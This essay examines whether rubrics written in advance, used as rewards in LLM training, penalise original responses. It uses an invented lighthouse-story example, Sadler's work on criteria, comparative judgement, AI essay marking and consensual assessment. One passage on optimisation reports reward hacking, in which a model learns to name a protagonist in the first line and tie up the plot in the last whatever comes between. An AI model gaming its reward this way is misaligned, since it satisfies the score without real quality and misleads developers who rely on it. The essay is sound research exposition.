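# Can rubrics written in advance reward originality in open-ended model outputs?

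## What a rubric reward is, and what counts as originality

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a response. Teachers grade essays with rubrics. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them to test and train models on open-ended tasks such as writing stories, medical advice or research plans, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. The author normally writes the rubric before any response exists. This makes scores easier to compare and explain, but the author has to guess what a good response will contain, and a response can be excellent in a way that nobody guessed. If rubrics systematically undervalue such responses, they measure quality inaccurately, and models trained on rubric scores may learn not to write them.

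### From a list of criteria to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and scoring. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring kind likelier. In mathematics and programming a computer can often work out the reward alone, by checking the final answer or by running the code against tests. A short story offers nothing of that sort to check. A rubric reward puts a rubric score in the place of the automatic check, and the procedure runs as follows:

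1. The developer takes a prompt and a rubric for it, with a weight w for each criterion.
2. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
3. A language model acting as judge (an LLM judge) reads each response and gives a mark s on each criterion: 1 if the response meets it, 0 if it does not.
4. A weighted average turns the marks into one reward.
5. The training algorithm compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model, so that responses above the group's average become likelier and responses below it become less likely.

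The weighted average in step 4 is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

or, in words, the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula in the training method of that name, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and 16 sampled responses. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1. Variants differ mainly in how they treat faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a response credit for each fault it avoids, whereas the formula in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) subtracts points for each fault it commits. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version with no formula at all, in which the judge reads the whole weighted list and then gives a single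 score.

### The lighthouse example

Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper's last night, and the model returns three responses. Response A is a competent, conventional story. Response B is an excellent story told as the station's maintenance log, by a keeper who never gives a name and whose entries stop before anything is resolved. Response C is fluent nonsense. Suppose also that experienced readers who have not seen the rubric clearly prefer B to A.

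| Criterion | Weight | A: conventional story | B: maintenance log | C: fluent nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Named protagonist | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict resolved | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensory description | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No language errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **6** | **1** |

The rewards for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. The effect of B's 0.6 depends on the other rewards in its group. In this group of three, the average is about 0.57, so B is slightly above it and the update makes the model a little more likely to write logs. In a group of sixteen with fourteen stories like A, one B and one C, the average is about 0.92. The same story with the same score is now well below average, so the update makes the model less likely to write logs.

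### Criteria known beforehand and criteria found in reading

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, by the education researcher D. Royce Sadler (2009), supplies much of the vocabulary for describing what went wrong with B. A preset criterion is fixed before anyone sees a response, as all five lines of the lighthouse rubric were. An emergent criterion is one that a judge finds relevant only on reading a particular response. A reader of B might notice that the flat technical entries convey the keeper's fear better than a description of fear would, and decide that this is the main reason the story works. No line in the rubric covers that observation. Sadler points out that a teacher who follows the procedure strictly has to discard it, because publishing a fixed list amounts to a contract with the students. There is no such contract with a model in training,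 so the case for excluding emergent criteria there has to rest on consistency and cost.

Sadler also distinguishes two ways of arriving at the total. In analytic scoring, the judge marks each criterion separately and a rule combines the marks, as in the formula above. In holistic scoring, the judge forms one overall judgement of the response. Holistic scoring can still use preset criteria, as in the single-score version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, where the judge works from a preset list. An experiment that compares an ordinary rubric with a free overall judgement therefore changes both the scoring method and whether the criteria are set in advance.

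Rubric designers currently expect preset criteria to cover a lot. The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, call for criteria that together can "evaluate any possible response to the task prompt". *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that no finite list can do this, because creative work may be valuable in ways the evaluator never anticipated. That is surely right, but every measure omits something. An omission biases scores against original work only if the omitted qualities appear more often in original responses than in conventional ones of equal quality, and whether they do is an empirical question.

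### Novelty, originality and the comparison set

Novelty is how much a response differs from a stated comparison set, whatever its quality. Originality is novelty in a response that also succeeds at its task. Response C may be unlike anything ever written about lighthouses, but it is worthless, so it can be novel without being original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the point that new things can lack value to Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense", and reports that most psychologists who define creativity require value as well as newness. Other papers use the two terms differently. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) treats "novelty" and "originality" as synonyms, and *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "originality" for difference alone and "novelty" for difference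 combined with quality.

Both properties depend on something outside the text. In one traditional way of scoring tests of divergent thinking, where people list, say, unusual uses for a brick, an answer earns a point only if nobody else in the sample gave it. The threshold for originality therefore changes with the size of the sample (*Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*). An answer that is unique among 50 people may well not be unique among 500, an effect that Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, call the "large sample penalty".

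Measures for language models have the same problem. Padmakumar and colleagues count the share of short word sequences in a model's output that do not occur in its training data. On a poetry task, the share for five-word sequences rose from 41% in a base model to 71% in the version trained further to follow instructions. An earlier study had found that such training lowers the same kind of measure. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier study compared outputs with a large collection of internet text rather than the model's own training data. NoveltyBench, a test described in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), uses no outside text. The model answers one prompt ten times, and its novelty score is the number of distinct kinds of answer it gives.

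The maintenance log is very novel compared with fifteen conventional stories from the same model, but much less novel compared with the many published stories that take the form of diaries, letters and official reports. If logs score well and the model therefore starts producing them by the dozen, the next log will not be novel within its group. Because originality requires novelty, it also depends on what the response is compared with, and somebody must also decide whether the response succeeds. If the rubric score decides this, B counts as only 60% successful, and the rubric is being tested against its own scores. The measure of success has to come from somewhere else, such as consensual assessment, in which experts independently rate a set of works against one another without a list of criteria.

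### Four ways to lose four points

*The criteria.* "Named protagonist" and "conflict resolved" describe a conventional story, which is not necessarily a good one, and no criterion covers what B does best. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists rigidity and missing criteria among nine ways a rubric can fail. Loosening the two rigid criteria to "a distinct central character" and "an ending that suits the story" would raise B's score to 10, but that only ties it with A because 10 is the maximum. Adding a criterion for inventive use of form, which B meets and A does not, could put B ahead. If the other five criteria stayed as they are, though, the new one would need a weight above 4, more than any current criterion has.

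*The adding-up rule.* This option keeps the marks fixed and changes only how they are combined. Sadler describes addition as fully compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. With yes-or-no marks this helps B very little, because superb sensory description earns the same 2 points as adequate sensory description, leaving no extra points to offset weaknesses elsewhere. Sadler mentions an alternative under which outstanding work on a single criterion can be enough for a top grade, but that requires marks fine enough to record "outstanding". Kim and Runco propose multiplying instead of adding, using a weighted geometric mean. This is attractive for a score built from originality and usefulness, because a response like C, with 1 for originality and 0 for usefulness, gets 0.5 from a plain average but 0 from the geometric mean. However, the same rule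 applied to the five lighthouse marks would also give B a zero.

The rule also includes weights, which can be badly wrong. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 rubrics by human experts put more weight on the less essential requirements, although a panel of expert personas simulated by a language model decided what was essential. In the lighthouse case, no choice of weights can put B above A, because A meets every criterion that B meets and two more. The rule can widen or narrow the gap between them, but reversing the order requires different criteria or finer marks.

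B's score of 6 assumes a judge who applies the rubric fairly. A judge who decides that a log is not really a short story takes away another 3 points, and one who also counts clipped log entries as language errors leaves B with 2 out of 10. Replacing the judge while keeping the response, the rubric and the rule the same isolates this cause. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with answers to medical and science questions, comparing cheaper judges with a panel of three leading models. On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, gave credit that the panel's majority refused in 19.8% of its marks, and refused credit that the majority gave in only 4.4%. Its errors were therefore mostly lenient, whereas B loses points because its judge is too strict. These figures are averages over ordinary answers, so they don't show whether the strict errors are concentrated on unusual ones.

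The judge and the rule can also interfere with each other. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges that report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. A criterion's actual influence is then its weight multiplied by its "reward gain", which is the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus the average for responses that do not. A judge can be nearly certain whether a protagonist has a name but is likely to be less sure about sensory description. The name would then probably count for more even though the two criteria have equal weights, which would put B at a disadvantage. Equalising the gains can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried it, using correct labels to guide the adjustment, the share of response groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset.

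Optimisation leaves B's score at 6 out of 10 but changes how often the model writes stories like B. In the group of sixteen above, the average rises as stories like A become more common, so a score that was once mildly encouraged starts to count against the response. Optimisation can also lead to reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the general finding that hard optimisation against a fixed, imperfect measure of quality ends with the reward rising while quality does not. For example, a model might learn to name a protagonist in the first line and reconcile all the characters in the last, whatever comes between. To isolate the effect of optimisation, a researcher can keep the rubric, the rule and the judge unchanged and compare responses from before and after training. A rubric used only to grade finished work, as in an examination, does not have this effect on the responses it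 has already graded.

### Telling a penalty from bad luck

One story scored too low proves very little. Another rubric author might have written "distinctive voice" where this one wrote "named protagonist", and B would have gained 2 points. Sadler proposes a stringent test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion and still not of high quality. The lighthouse rubric fails the first part of this test because of B alone. But a single counterexample is enough to fail the test, and a list can be insufficient without being biased in any particular direction.

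Finding out whether rubrics systematically penalize originality takes many prompts, several rubrics for each prompt written by people working separately, a stated comparison set for novelty, and quality ratings from people who have not seen the rubrics. The researcher can then take responses that those people rated equally good and check whether the rubric score falls as novelty rises. If rubrics underrate some unusual responses and overrate others to about the same extent, they are unreliable for unusual work, which is a different fault. If they mostly underrate unusual responses, across rubrics and prompts, the penalty is systematic, and the researcher can look for its source by swapping the criteria, the rule and the judge one at a time.

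Holding quality equal is essential here. Padmakumar and colleagues made a model's word choices progressively more random and found that novelty in the bare sense kept rising, but past a certain point the writing got worse. A set of highly novel responses is therefore likely to include many like C, which a sound rubric should score low. If quality isn't held equal, we should expect a negative correlation between novelty and rubric score even from an unbiased rubric.

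The independent ratings are also only judgements. Sadler, who favours reconsidering holistic grading, concedes that it can be verified only by further subjective judgement. If expert readers also mark down unfamiliar work, scores from a rubric with the same bias will closely match their ratings, and the comparison will show no penalty.

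## University essays graded by preset criteria

In many university departments, teachers gave each essay a single overall grade (holistic grading) until the mid-1990s, when lists with a separate mark for each criterion (analytic grading) began to take over. Sadler argues that this change distorts the grading of divergent work, such as term papers, designs and performances, which students can do well in very different ways. He claims that even if graders never made mistakes, the two methods would give many works different grades, and the holistic grades, properly reached, would represent quality better. In that case, the fault would have to lie in the criteria or in the rule that adds up the marks.

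### When the total looks wrong

In Sadler's account, teachers form a view of the whole essay while noting particular strengths and faults, and often work out the separate marks afterwards. They seldom read an essay once for each criterion. An essay that strikes the grader as brilliant may miss the top grade when the marks are added up, because that grade requires outstanding work on every criterion. If a rubric has six criteria worth 10 points each, an essay with 10 for argument, 10 for insight and 7 for everything else gets 48 out of 60. An essay with 8 for everything gets the same total, even if the grader thinks it is merely sound and the first essay is the best of the year.

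Sometimes the grader can identify what the total leaves out, because the essay's main strength falls under a criterion that isn't on the list. Sadler says that before calling such a criterion emergent, the grader must check that it isn't already listed under another name or covered by a combination of listed criteria. If it isn't, the grader may not reward it by raising the other marks. The grader must also decide whether to tell the student about it, which is awkward because the list was published to show students the real grounds for their grades. In other cases, the essay has a quality that the grader can't name.

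Many graders adjust the marks for individual criteria to fit their overall judgement of the essay. Some choose the total first and then divide the points among the criteria, a habit researchers described in 1963 among beginning markers of school compositions. Others mark each criterion in good faith, find that the total looks wrong and change the marks until it looks right. They rarely revise their overall judgement instead, because it comes from long engagement with the whole text and they trust it more. Graders are also reluctant to talk about these adjustments. Sadler cites a study of English teachers who relied on their overall judgement but regarded doing so as "transgressive".

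In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers from two universities to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did used them mostly afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade.

A department can therefore have a rubric that undervalues original essays and still give those essays good grades, as long as its graders overrule the rubric when it matters. A rubric reward normally lacks this correction, because nobody goes back to change the marks. Overruling the rubric also makes the effect of rubrics hard to study in real courses, because grades that look analytic may be holistic grades with the marks filled in later.

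### Why a longer list does not solve the problem

Missing criteria can be added to a rubric, but any usable list will still leave out most of the possible criteria, including some that are important for particular essays. Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, and he did not think the collection was complete. An ordinary rubric has between 6 and 12.

Listing all 50 criteria would cause other problems. Criteria that seem separate can overlap when a teacher applies them to an actual essay. A teacher who has already marked "argument", "structure" and "coherence" may have nothing left to assess under "clarity". Some criteria can't be listed at all, because experienced graders recognise them but can't put them into words. Sadler draws here on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and not through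 written instructions.

Criteria can also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and two features together may make a work much better or worse than either would alone. For example, a nameless hero and a missing ending would weaken most conventional stories, but they are convincing in the lighthouse story told as a maintenance log, because station logs don't introduce their authors or wrap up their plots. If each criterion is marked separately and the marks are added, the story loses marks for both features, even though a reader would see them as parts of one consistent idea. A special rule for logs would fix this, but the rubric's writer would have to anticipate that a story might take that form.

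None of this shows a bias against originality, but another detail in Sadler's account suggests one. He mentions, without developing the point, that teachers sometimes compile their lists by picking the criteria that appear most often in other lists. These criteria probably describe what good essays usually have in common, so an essay that is good for an uncommon reason is less likely to meet them.

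A teacher can also list "originality" as a criterion, and Sadler mentions it as an example of one. This lets the grader reward something unforeseen by making a small holistic judgement within the analytic scheme, but it limits the marks that judgement can award. If originality is one of six equal criteria, even the most original essay can gain only a sixth of the marks for it, and it may lose more than that on the other five.

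### Applying the sufficiency test

A list of criteria fails Sadler's test if outstanding work doesn't excel on every criterion, or if work that does well on every criterion can still be poor. The lighthouse rubric fails the first part because the log is outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion. It fails the second part too, since it is easy to invent a poor story that meets all the criteria. Keeper Tom Harker quarrels with his daughter, who wants him to retire, and they make up at dawn. The story mentions the smell of salt and paraffin, and its grammar is perfect. It scores 10 out of 10, the same as a much better conventional story.

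Adding the criterion for inventive use of form, with a weight of 5, puts the log (11 out of 15) ahead of the competent conventional story (10). But the Harker story told backwards for no particular reason scores 15, while a superb story in an entirely traditional form can score no more than 10. The repaired list therefore fails both parts of the test again.

Probably no short list of criteria for fiction could pass the test, so a pass-or-fail version would do little to show which of two rubrics is better. Sadler treats sufficiency as a matter of degree. That suggests a more useful version, where researchers count how many outstanding works score badly and how many high-scoring works are poor.

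### Weak points in the argument

Sadler supplies no such counts. His observations come from conversations with academics, some of whom recognised the anomalies at once and others only after he had described them in detail. These conversations can show that the anomalies occur, but not how often. He also says that the discrepancies run in both directions, and that only their existence matters for his purposes. Some essays are better than their marks, while others do well on every criterion but seem mediocre as a whole. He remarks that people speak more often of things being "more than the sum of their parts" than less, but how often people use a phrase is weak evidence about essays. The balance between the two directions is crucial to the question of originality, and he doesn't settle it. Researchers have, however, measured how much of an overall score the criteria explain in an international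 test of creative thinking.

He also exempts an important class of tasks, in which the criteria cover everything that counts as quality. For example, students might have to devise a method for solving a type of problem, where all that matters is whether it works, how much time and other resources it needs, and how well it copes with difficult cases. A bizarre method that does well on all three gets full marks. So preset criteria don't always penalize originality, even when the task is open-ended. The risk is greatest when they describe what a work should look like, as "named protagonist" does, and least when they measure what it achieves. Essays and stories are difficult because much of what they achieve is an effect on readers, which nobody can measure without asking them.

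Sadler's claim that holistic grades are truer is the hardest part of his argument to accept. In other fields, researchers have found that simple formulas sometimes matched or beat expert judgement, occasionally even with equal or random weights. Sadler replies that essay grading is different because its criteria aren't real measurements, its weights are chosen arbitrarily, and no later outcome shows which grade was right. But that last point also applies to holistic grades. He argues that holistic judgement is truer because it can take in more of the work, but a grader who takes in more may also take in irrelevant things. His own list of the known faults of holistic grading includes the influence of the previous essay, knowledge of the student's personality, prejudice about race or gender, and standards that drift over hours of grading.

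### What students and graders gain from criteria

Teachers publish criteria partly out of fairness, so that students know what the task requires before they begin and everyone is graded on the same criteria. Jönsson and Prins (2019), introducing the collection *Transparency in Assessment*, report research in which explicit criteria improved students' performance, reduced their anxiety and helped them plan and check their own work. Susan Brookhart's review in the same collection found that most rubrics in higher education helped students learn, whatever their design.

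Some people also fear that students who know the criteria will write to them and become less creative. This would be a human counterpart to training a model on a rubric reward. Jönsson and Prins point out that these fears rest mostly on anecdotes and personal experience, and that there is little empirical research on the supposed harm. The evidence of benefit also leaves the effect on creativity unclear, because in studies that report better performance, it is often unclear whether the test called for convergent thinking, which aims at a known answer, or divergent thinking. Better scores on convergent tasks would be weak evidence of originality.

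The effect of clearer criteria may also depend on how well students already perform. In a study of primary school science, clearer criteria had no consistent effect overall, but low-performing pupils improved dramatically and high-performing ones much less. Jönsson and Prins add that strong students sometimes choose to ignore the criteria, which a model trained on a rubric reward can't do. If strong students often ignore them, published rubrics may improve the weakest work without changing the best work much.

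The other traditional argument for rubrics is that they make grading more consistent. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies of how closely markers agree. In one, correlations between first and second markers in British psychology degrees ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. In the other, correlations between pairs of markers who worked blind ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two markers' grades rose and fell in perfect step.) At the lower end of these ranges, a student's grade depends a good deal on who reads the essay.

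Written criteria improve the consistency of grading less than one might hope. *Pair2Score* (2026) notes that the reliability of rubric scores depends on how well the raters are trained and the rubric is designed. Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, used a version of the repertory grid, an interview method that brings out the distinctions a person makes in practice, to study the criteria assessors actually use. According to Corsi and colleagues' summary of the result, even experienced assessors in the same department interpret and apply criteria differently. Sadler adds that graders who agree on a total often disagree about the marks that make it up. Adding the marks together helps hide this disagreement, because many more combinations produce a middling total than a very high or very low one.

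These differences are also a reason not to simply abolish the list. Graders without a rubric still have criteria, but these vary from grader to grader, and neither the students nor the other graders can see them. An original essay may then get a top grade from one reader and a poor one from the next, whereas under a bad rubric it would lose marks every time. Using several independent readers would reduce the role of luck, and psychologists who study creativity use panels of experts for much the same reason.

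### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement is a way to pool many readers without giving them a rubric. A judge reads two scripts and decides which is better overall. Other judges do the same with other pairs, and a statistical model turns the decisions into a scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone supplied the reasoning in 1927: people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they give one thing a number. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assigns each script a quality value q such that

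P(script i beats script j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qᵢ − qⱼ))

Two scripts with equal values each win half the time. A script that is 1 point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points higher about 88%. A computer finds the values that make the judges' decisions most probable. The judges don't have to compare every pair of scripts. If the maintenance log beats the competent conventional story 73% of the time, and that story beats the Harker story 73% of the time, the log is rated 2 points above the Harker story even though nobody compared them.

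This lets judges use emergent criteria. A judge can choose the log for its flat, frightening entries without checking whether that reason is on a list. But the scale still reflects the majority. If half the judges choose the log over almost everything else and the other half almost never choose it, it will finish in the middle, close to a story that everyone considers average. Original work that divides its readers can therefore do badly under comparative judgement for reasons unrelated to criteria.

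Comparative judgement usually produces reliable scales. *Comparative Judgement*, by the exam board AQA, cites a review in which scale separation reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. That is higher than examiners with a mark scheme usually achieve. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many judges see each script in comparative judgement, while an ordinary exam script may have only one marker. High reliability also doesn't show that the judges are responding to quality, since judges who always chose the longer essay would be extremely reliable too.

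*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods on the same pool of experts. A language model wrote legal documents for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either scored the three versions of a task with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better version in each pair. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. With only three versions to rank, one swap changes a correlation a lot. The gap was smaller in individual decisions, where the lawyers put the intended better version ahead in 66.9% of direct choices and 54.2% of comparisons between rubric scores. Guessing would give 50%. Each choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and each rubric score took 4.7.

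The marks on separate criteria help explain the rubrics' poor performance. When Yang and colleagues compared versions meant to differ in quality one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The result is harder to interpret because the better versions were usually longer. When the researchers reversed this for some pairs, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Some of that preference may be legitimate, because thorough legal analysis takes space. The versions were meant to differ in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance, but not originality, so the experiment is good evidence that expert rubrics can miss quality but doesn't show that they miss originality in particular.

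It also leaves open whether the lawyers did better because they had no criteria or because they were comparing. Work with LLM judges helps to separate these explanations. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had a model compare pairs of essays with the rubric still in its instructions, and showed it every pair in both orders because models can favour an essay for its position. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that, on one collection of essays by learners of English, agreement with human scores was 0.633, against 0.021 when the same model scored essays one at a time. On that measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Comparison greatly improved agreement there even though the model still had the criteria. But *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study of US exams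 in which a model that compared pairs with a rubric did no better than one that scored single answers with it.

### AI judges in schools and universities

No More Marking, an organisation that runs comparative judgement for schools, trialled AI judges in March 2025 and later reported in its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* that the AI judges had assessed more than 200,000 pieces of writing. It had first asked language models to mark pieces one at a time, and they made baffling errors, but comparing pieces worked much better. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a round with about 70,000 pieces by pupils in the first three years of secondary school, at 177 schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions on pairs, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. Two humans agree about 85% of the time on creative writing, according to Christodoulou and Wheadon in *The black box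 of AI assessment*.

These figures are impressive, but they come from an organisation that sells the service. They suggest that AI judges agree with most teachers about most school writing. They are less informative about unusual writing, because a prejudice against it could easily go unnoticed among the 17% of decisions where teachers and AI differed. No More Marking examined the most extreme disagreements and attributed them all to human error, such as a teacher giving up on bad handwriting, but a small, regular penalty on unconventional pieces wouldn't show up among the extremes. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that AI still has trouble with responses unlike its training data, and they recommend that humans make 10% of the judgements. The rules of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, go further. Its *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that AI may not be the only means of deciding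 a student's mark.

Corsi and colleagues had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, one at a time. On average, the models marked essays that humans had placed in the top class (70 and above) 11.9 points lower than the human markers did, and marked essays below 50 about 11.6 points higher. Deborah Talmi, who led the project, says in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* that such marking "underestimates brilliance".

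The models' marks bunched in the middle, and the models themselves are a more likely cause than the rubric. Corsi and colleagues tested every model with no rubric, with a short summary of the grade boundaries and with the university's full rubric. The full rubric made no model more accurate and made one clearly worse. Two of the three models gave their best results with no rubric, but their marks still bunched in the middle. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, so averaging their marks didn't fix the problem, and their marks followed surface features such as vocabulary more closely than human marks did.

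Some of the 11.9 points is regression to the mean. Human marks are partly luck, and the essays with the highest marks had more good luck on average, so any second marker, human or AI, would tend to place them lower. The models' marks were also less spread out than the human ones at every university, which luck in the human marks doesn't explain. A first-class essay also isn't necessarily original; it may be thorough, accurate and entirely orthodox. Corsi and colleagues didn't measure originality, so their results can't show whether the original essays in the top class lost more marks than the orthodox ones.

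## Expert panels rating poems and stories without criteria

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile formalized consensual assessment, in which experts independently rate works without preset criteria. Each work's score is the average of its ratings. Creativity researchers often call the technique their gold standard.

### How a panel works

Amabile wanted to study how circumstances, such as the promise of a reward, affect creativity. Most existing creativity tests resembled personality or IQ tests, which bring out lasting differences between people, and those differences would have obscured the effects she was looking for. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe the procedure she developed:

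1. Everyone gets the same open-ended task. In one common version, people have about 15 minutes to make a silly collage from card, glue and coloured paper shapes.
2. The researcher recruits judges with roughly equal experience of that kind of work. They don't have to be distinguished artists, but they must have seen enough of it to have standards of their own.
3. Each judge works alone, without training, a definition or a list of criteria.
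4. The judges rate the works relative to one another. If they used the standards of great poetry, they might give every student poem the lowest mark.
5. Each judge sees the works in a different random order. Otherwise all the judges might get tired at the same point, and their similar ratings would look like agreement.
6. When the task is new to the technique, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. This lets the researcher check whether "creative" just means well made or pleasant.
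7. The researcher calculates how reliable the ratings are. A figure of 0.70 or more is usually acceptable, and the researcher then averages the ratings.

Some instructions to judges explicitly leave creativity undefined. *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) quotes instructions that Baer wrote for judges of children's stories: "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery".

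### Why agreement serves as the definition

Amabile used two definitions of creativity. In her theory, a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task, which is close to what originality means here. This definition doesn't tell a researcher how to measure the novelty or appropriateness of a collage, so for measurement she defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey and colleagues compare this with physical attractiveness, because observers can agree about who is attractive even though nobody can write down objective criteria that determine it.

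Researchers had used judges before, but they had often given the judges a definition of creativity or trained them to agree. Agreement among trained judges may show only that the training worked. If untrained judges agree without talking to each other, they are probably responding to something in the works, although it might not be creativity.

Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, explain why even experts using the technique must judge without rubrics. If a psychologist tells poets how to judge poems, the poets apply the psychologist's views instead of the expertise they were chosen for. Kaufman and Baer add that there are rarely clear criteria for how well a creative idea suits its task, because creativity "is expected to include the unexpected". Sadler raised the same problem about essays.

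### Ten poets and 106 students

The best-known comparison of experts and non-experts is Kaufman, Baer and colleagues' (2008) *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, in which 205 college students spent about ten minutes writing a haiku on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6. The researchers asked both groups to sort the poems into low, medium and high on a first reading and to give numbers on a second, with roughly as many poems at each level.

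The students' ratings were more reliable than the poets', with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.935 compared with 0.832. Cronbach's alpha treats each judge like a question in a test and estimates how consistent the combined score is. But the correlation between the two panels' average ratings was only 0.22, so they had very different ideas about which poems were creative.

The students' high figure comes mainly from their number. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average over n judges, if the average correlation between two judges is r:

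R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose each rating is the sum of a view that all the judges share and a personal quirk. The shared view accounts for a fraction r of the variance in one judge's ratings, and the quirks account for the other 1 − r. Averaging n judges' ratings leaves the shared part unchanged, but the quirks partly cancel out, so their contribution shrinks to (1 − r)/n. Reliability is the shared part divided by the total, which gives the formula above.

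The formula can also be run backwards to find how well individual poets agreed:

r = R / (n − (n − 1)R) = 0.832 / (10 − 9 × 0.832) ≈ 0.33

So two poets chosen at random agreed only modestly, even though the average of all ten was quite reliable. The same calculation for the students gives about 0.12. With these two values, panels of different sizes would have the following reliabilities:

| Number of judges | Poets (r = 0.33) | Students (r = 0.12) |
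|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 106 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Five poets would pass the usual reliability threshold of 0.70, while ten students would fall well short of it. Random noise doesn't explain the disagreement between the two panels, because correcting their correlation for the unreliability of both averages raises it only from 0.22 to about 0.24. The students weakly shared a standard that differed from the poets'.

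Baer and colleagues had found even higher reliability with school writing. They studied 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American 8th-graders, aged about 13 or 14. The students had written them for various class assignments, whereas the original technique required all the works to respond to the same task. Thirteen experts rated every piece: five writers or editors, four teachers and four psychologists who study creativity. Reliability was 0.940 for the stories, 0.957 for the narratives and 0.868 for the poems.

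Working backwards again gives average correlations between two judges of about 0.55, 0.63 and 0.34. The figure for poems is almost the same as in the haiku study. Baer and colleagues also checked three randomly chosen pairs of judges for each kind of writing and found higher averages of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66. I give more weight to the figures based on the whole panel, because 13 judges form 78 pairs and three is a small sample of them.

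Baer and colleagues think the high reliability probably reflects the unusually wide range of creativity in a national sample. Judges agree more easily when some works are obviously much better than others. Sixteen answers by one language model to the same prompt are likely to be more alike, so a panel that agreed closely on the school stories might agree much less on those answers.

### What a panel would cost as a reward

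If a developer replaced a rubric with a panel of ten experts and had them rate 16 stories per prompt, each prompt would need 160 ratings. At three minutes a rating, that is eight hours of expert work, so 1,000 prompts would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The developer also couldn't reuse the ratings for long, because the model changes during training and writes new stories. Even for ordinary research, Baer and McKool (2014) warn in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* that panels take a lot of resources, and *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls scoring creativity "notoriously cumbersome".

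Training might not need ten judges per story, though. Random disagreement makes a reward noisy, but much of the noise should cancel out over thousands of prompts because it doesn't consistently push the model in one direction. One rating per story from a changing pool of experts would cut the work to 800 hours. Tastes shared by most of the experts would not cancel out, even over many stories.

A more practical use for a full panel is to check whether a rubric penalizes originality. Ten experts could rate 200 stories in about 100 hours of combined work, which is feasible for an occasional test but too slow for every training step.

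### How expert the judges need to be

Students are much cheaper raters than poets, and may be good enough for some kinds of work. Kaufman and Baer report a companion study of short stories in which expert and student ratings had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 for the poems. Reaching that level still took more than 100 students, because random groups of ten had an average reliability of only 0.53, while the experts reached 0.92. Kaufman and Baer would accept such student ratings for comparing groups in research, but not for important decisions about individuals.

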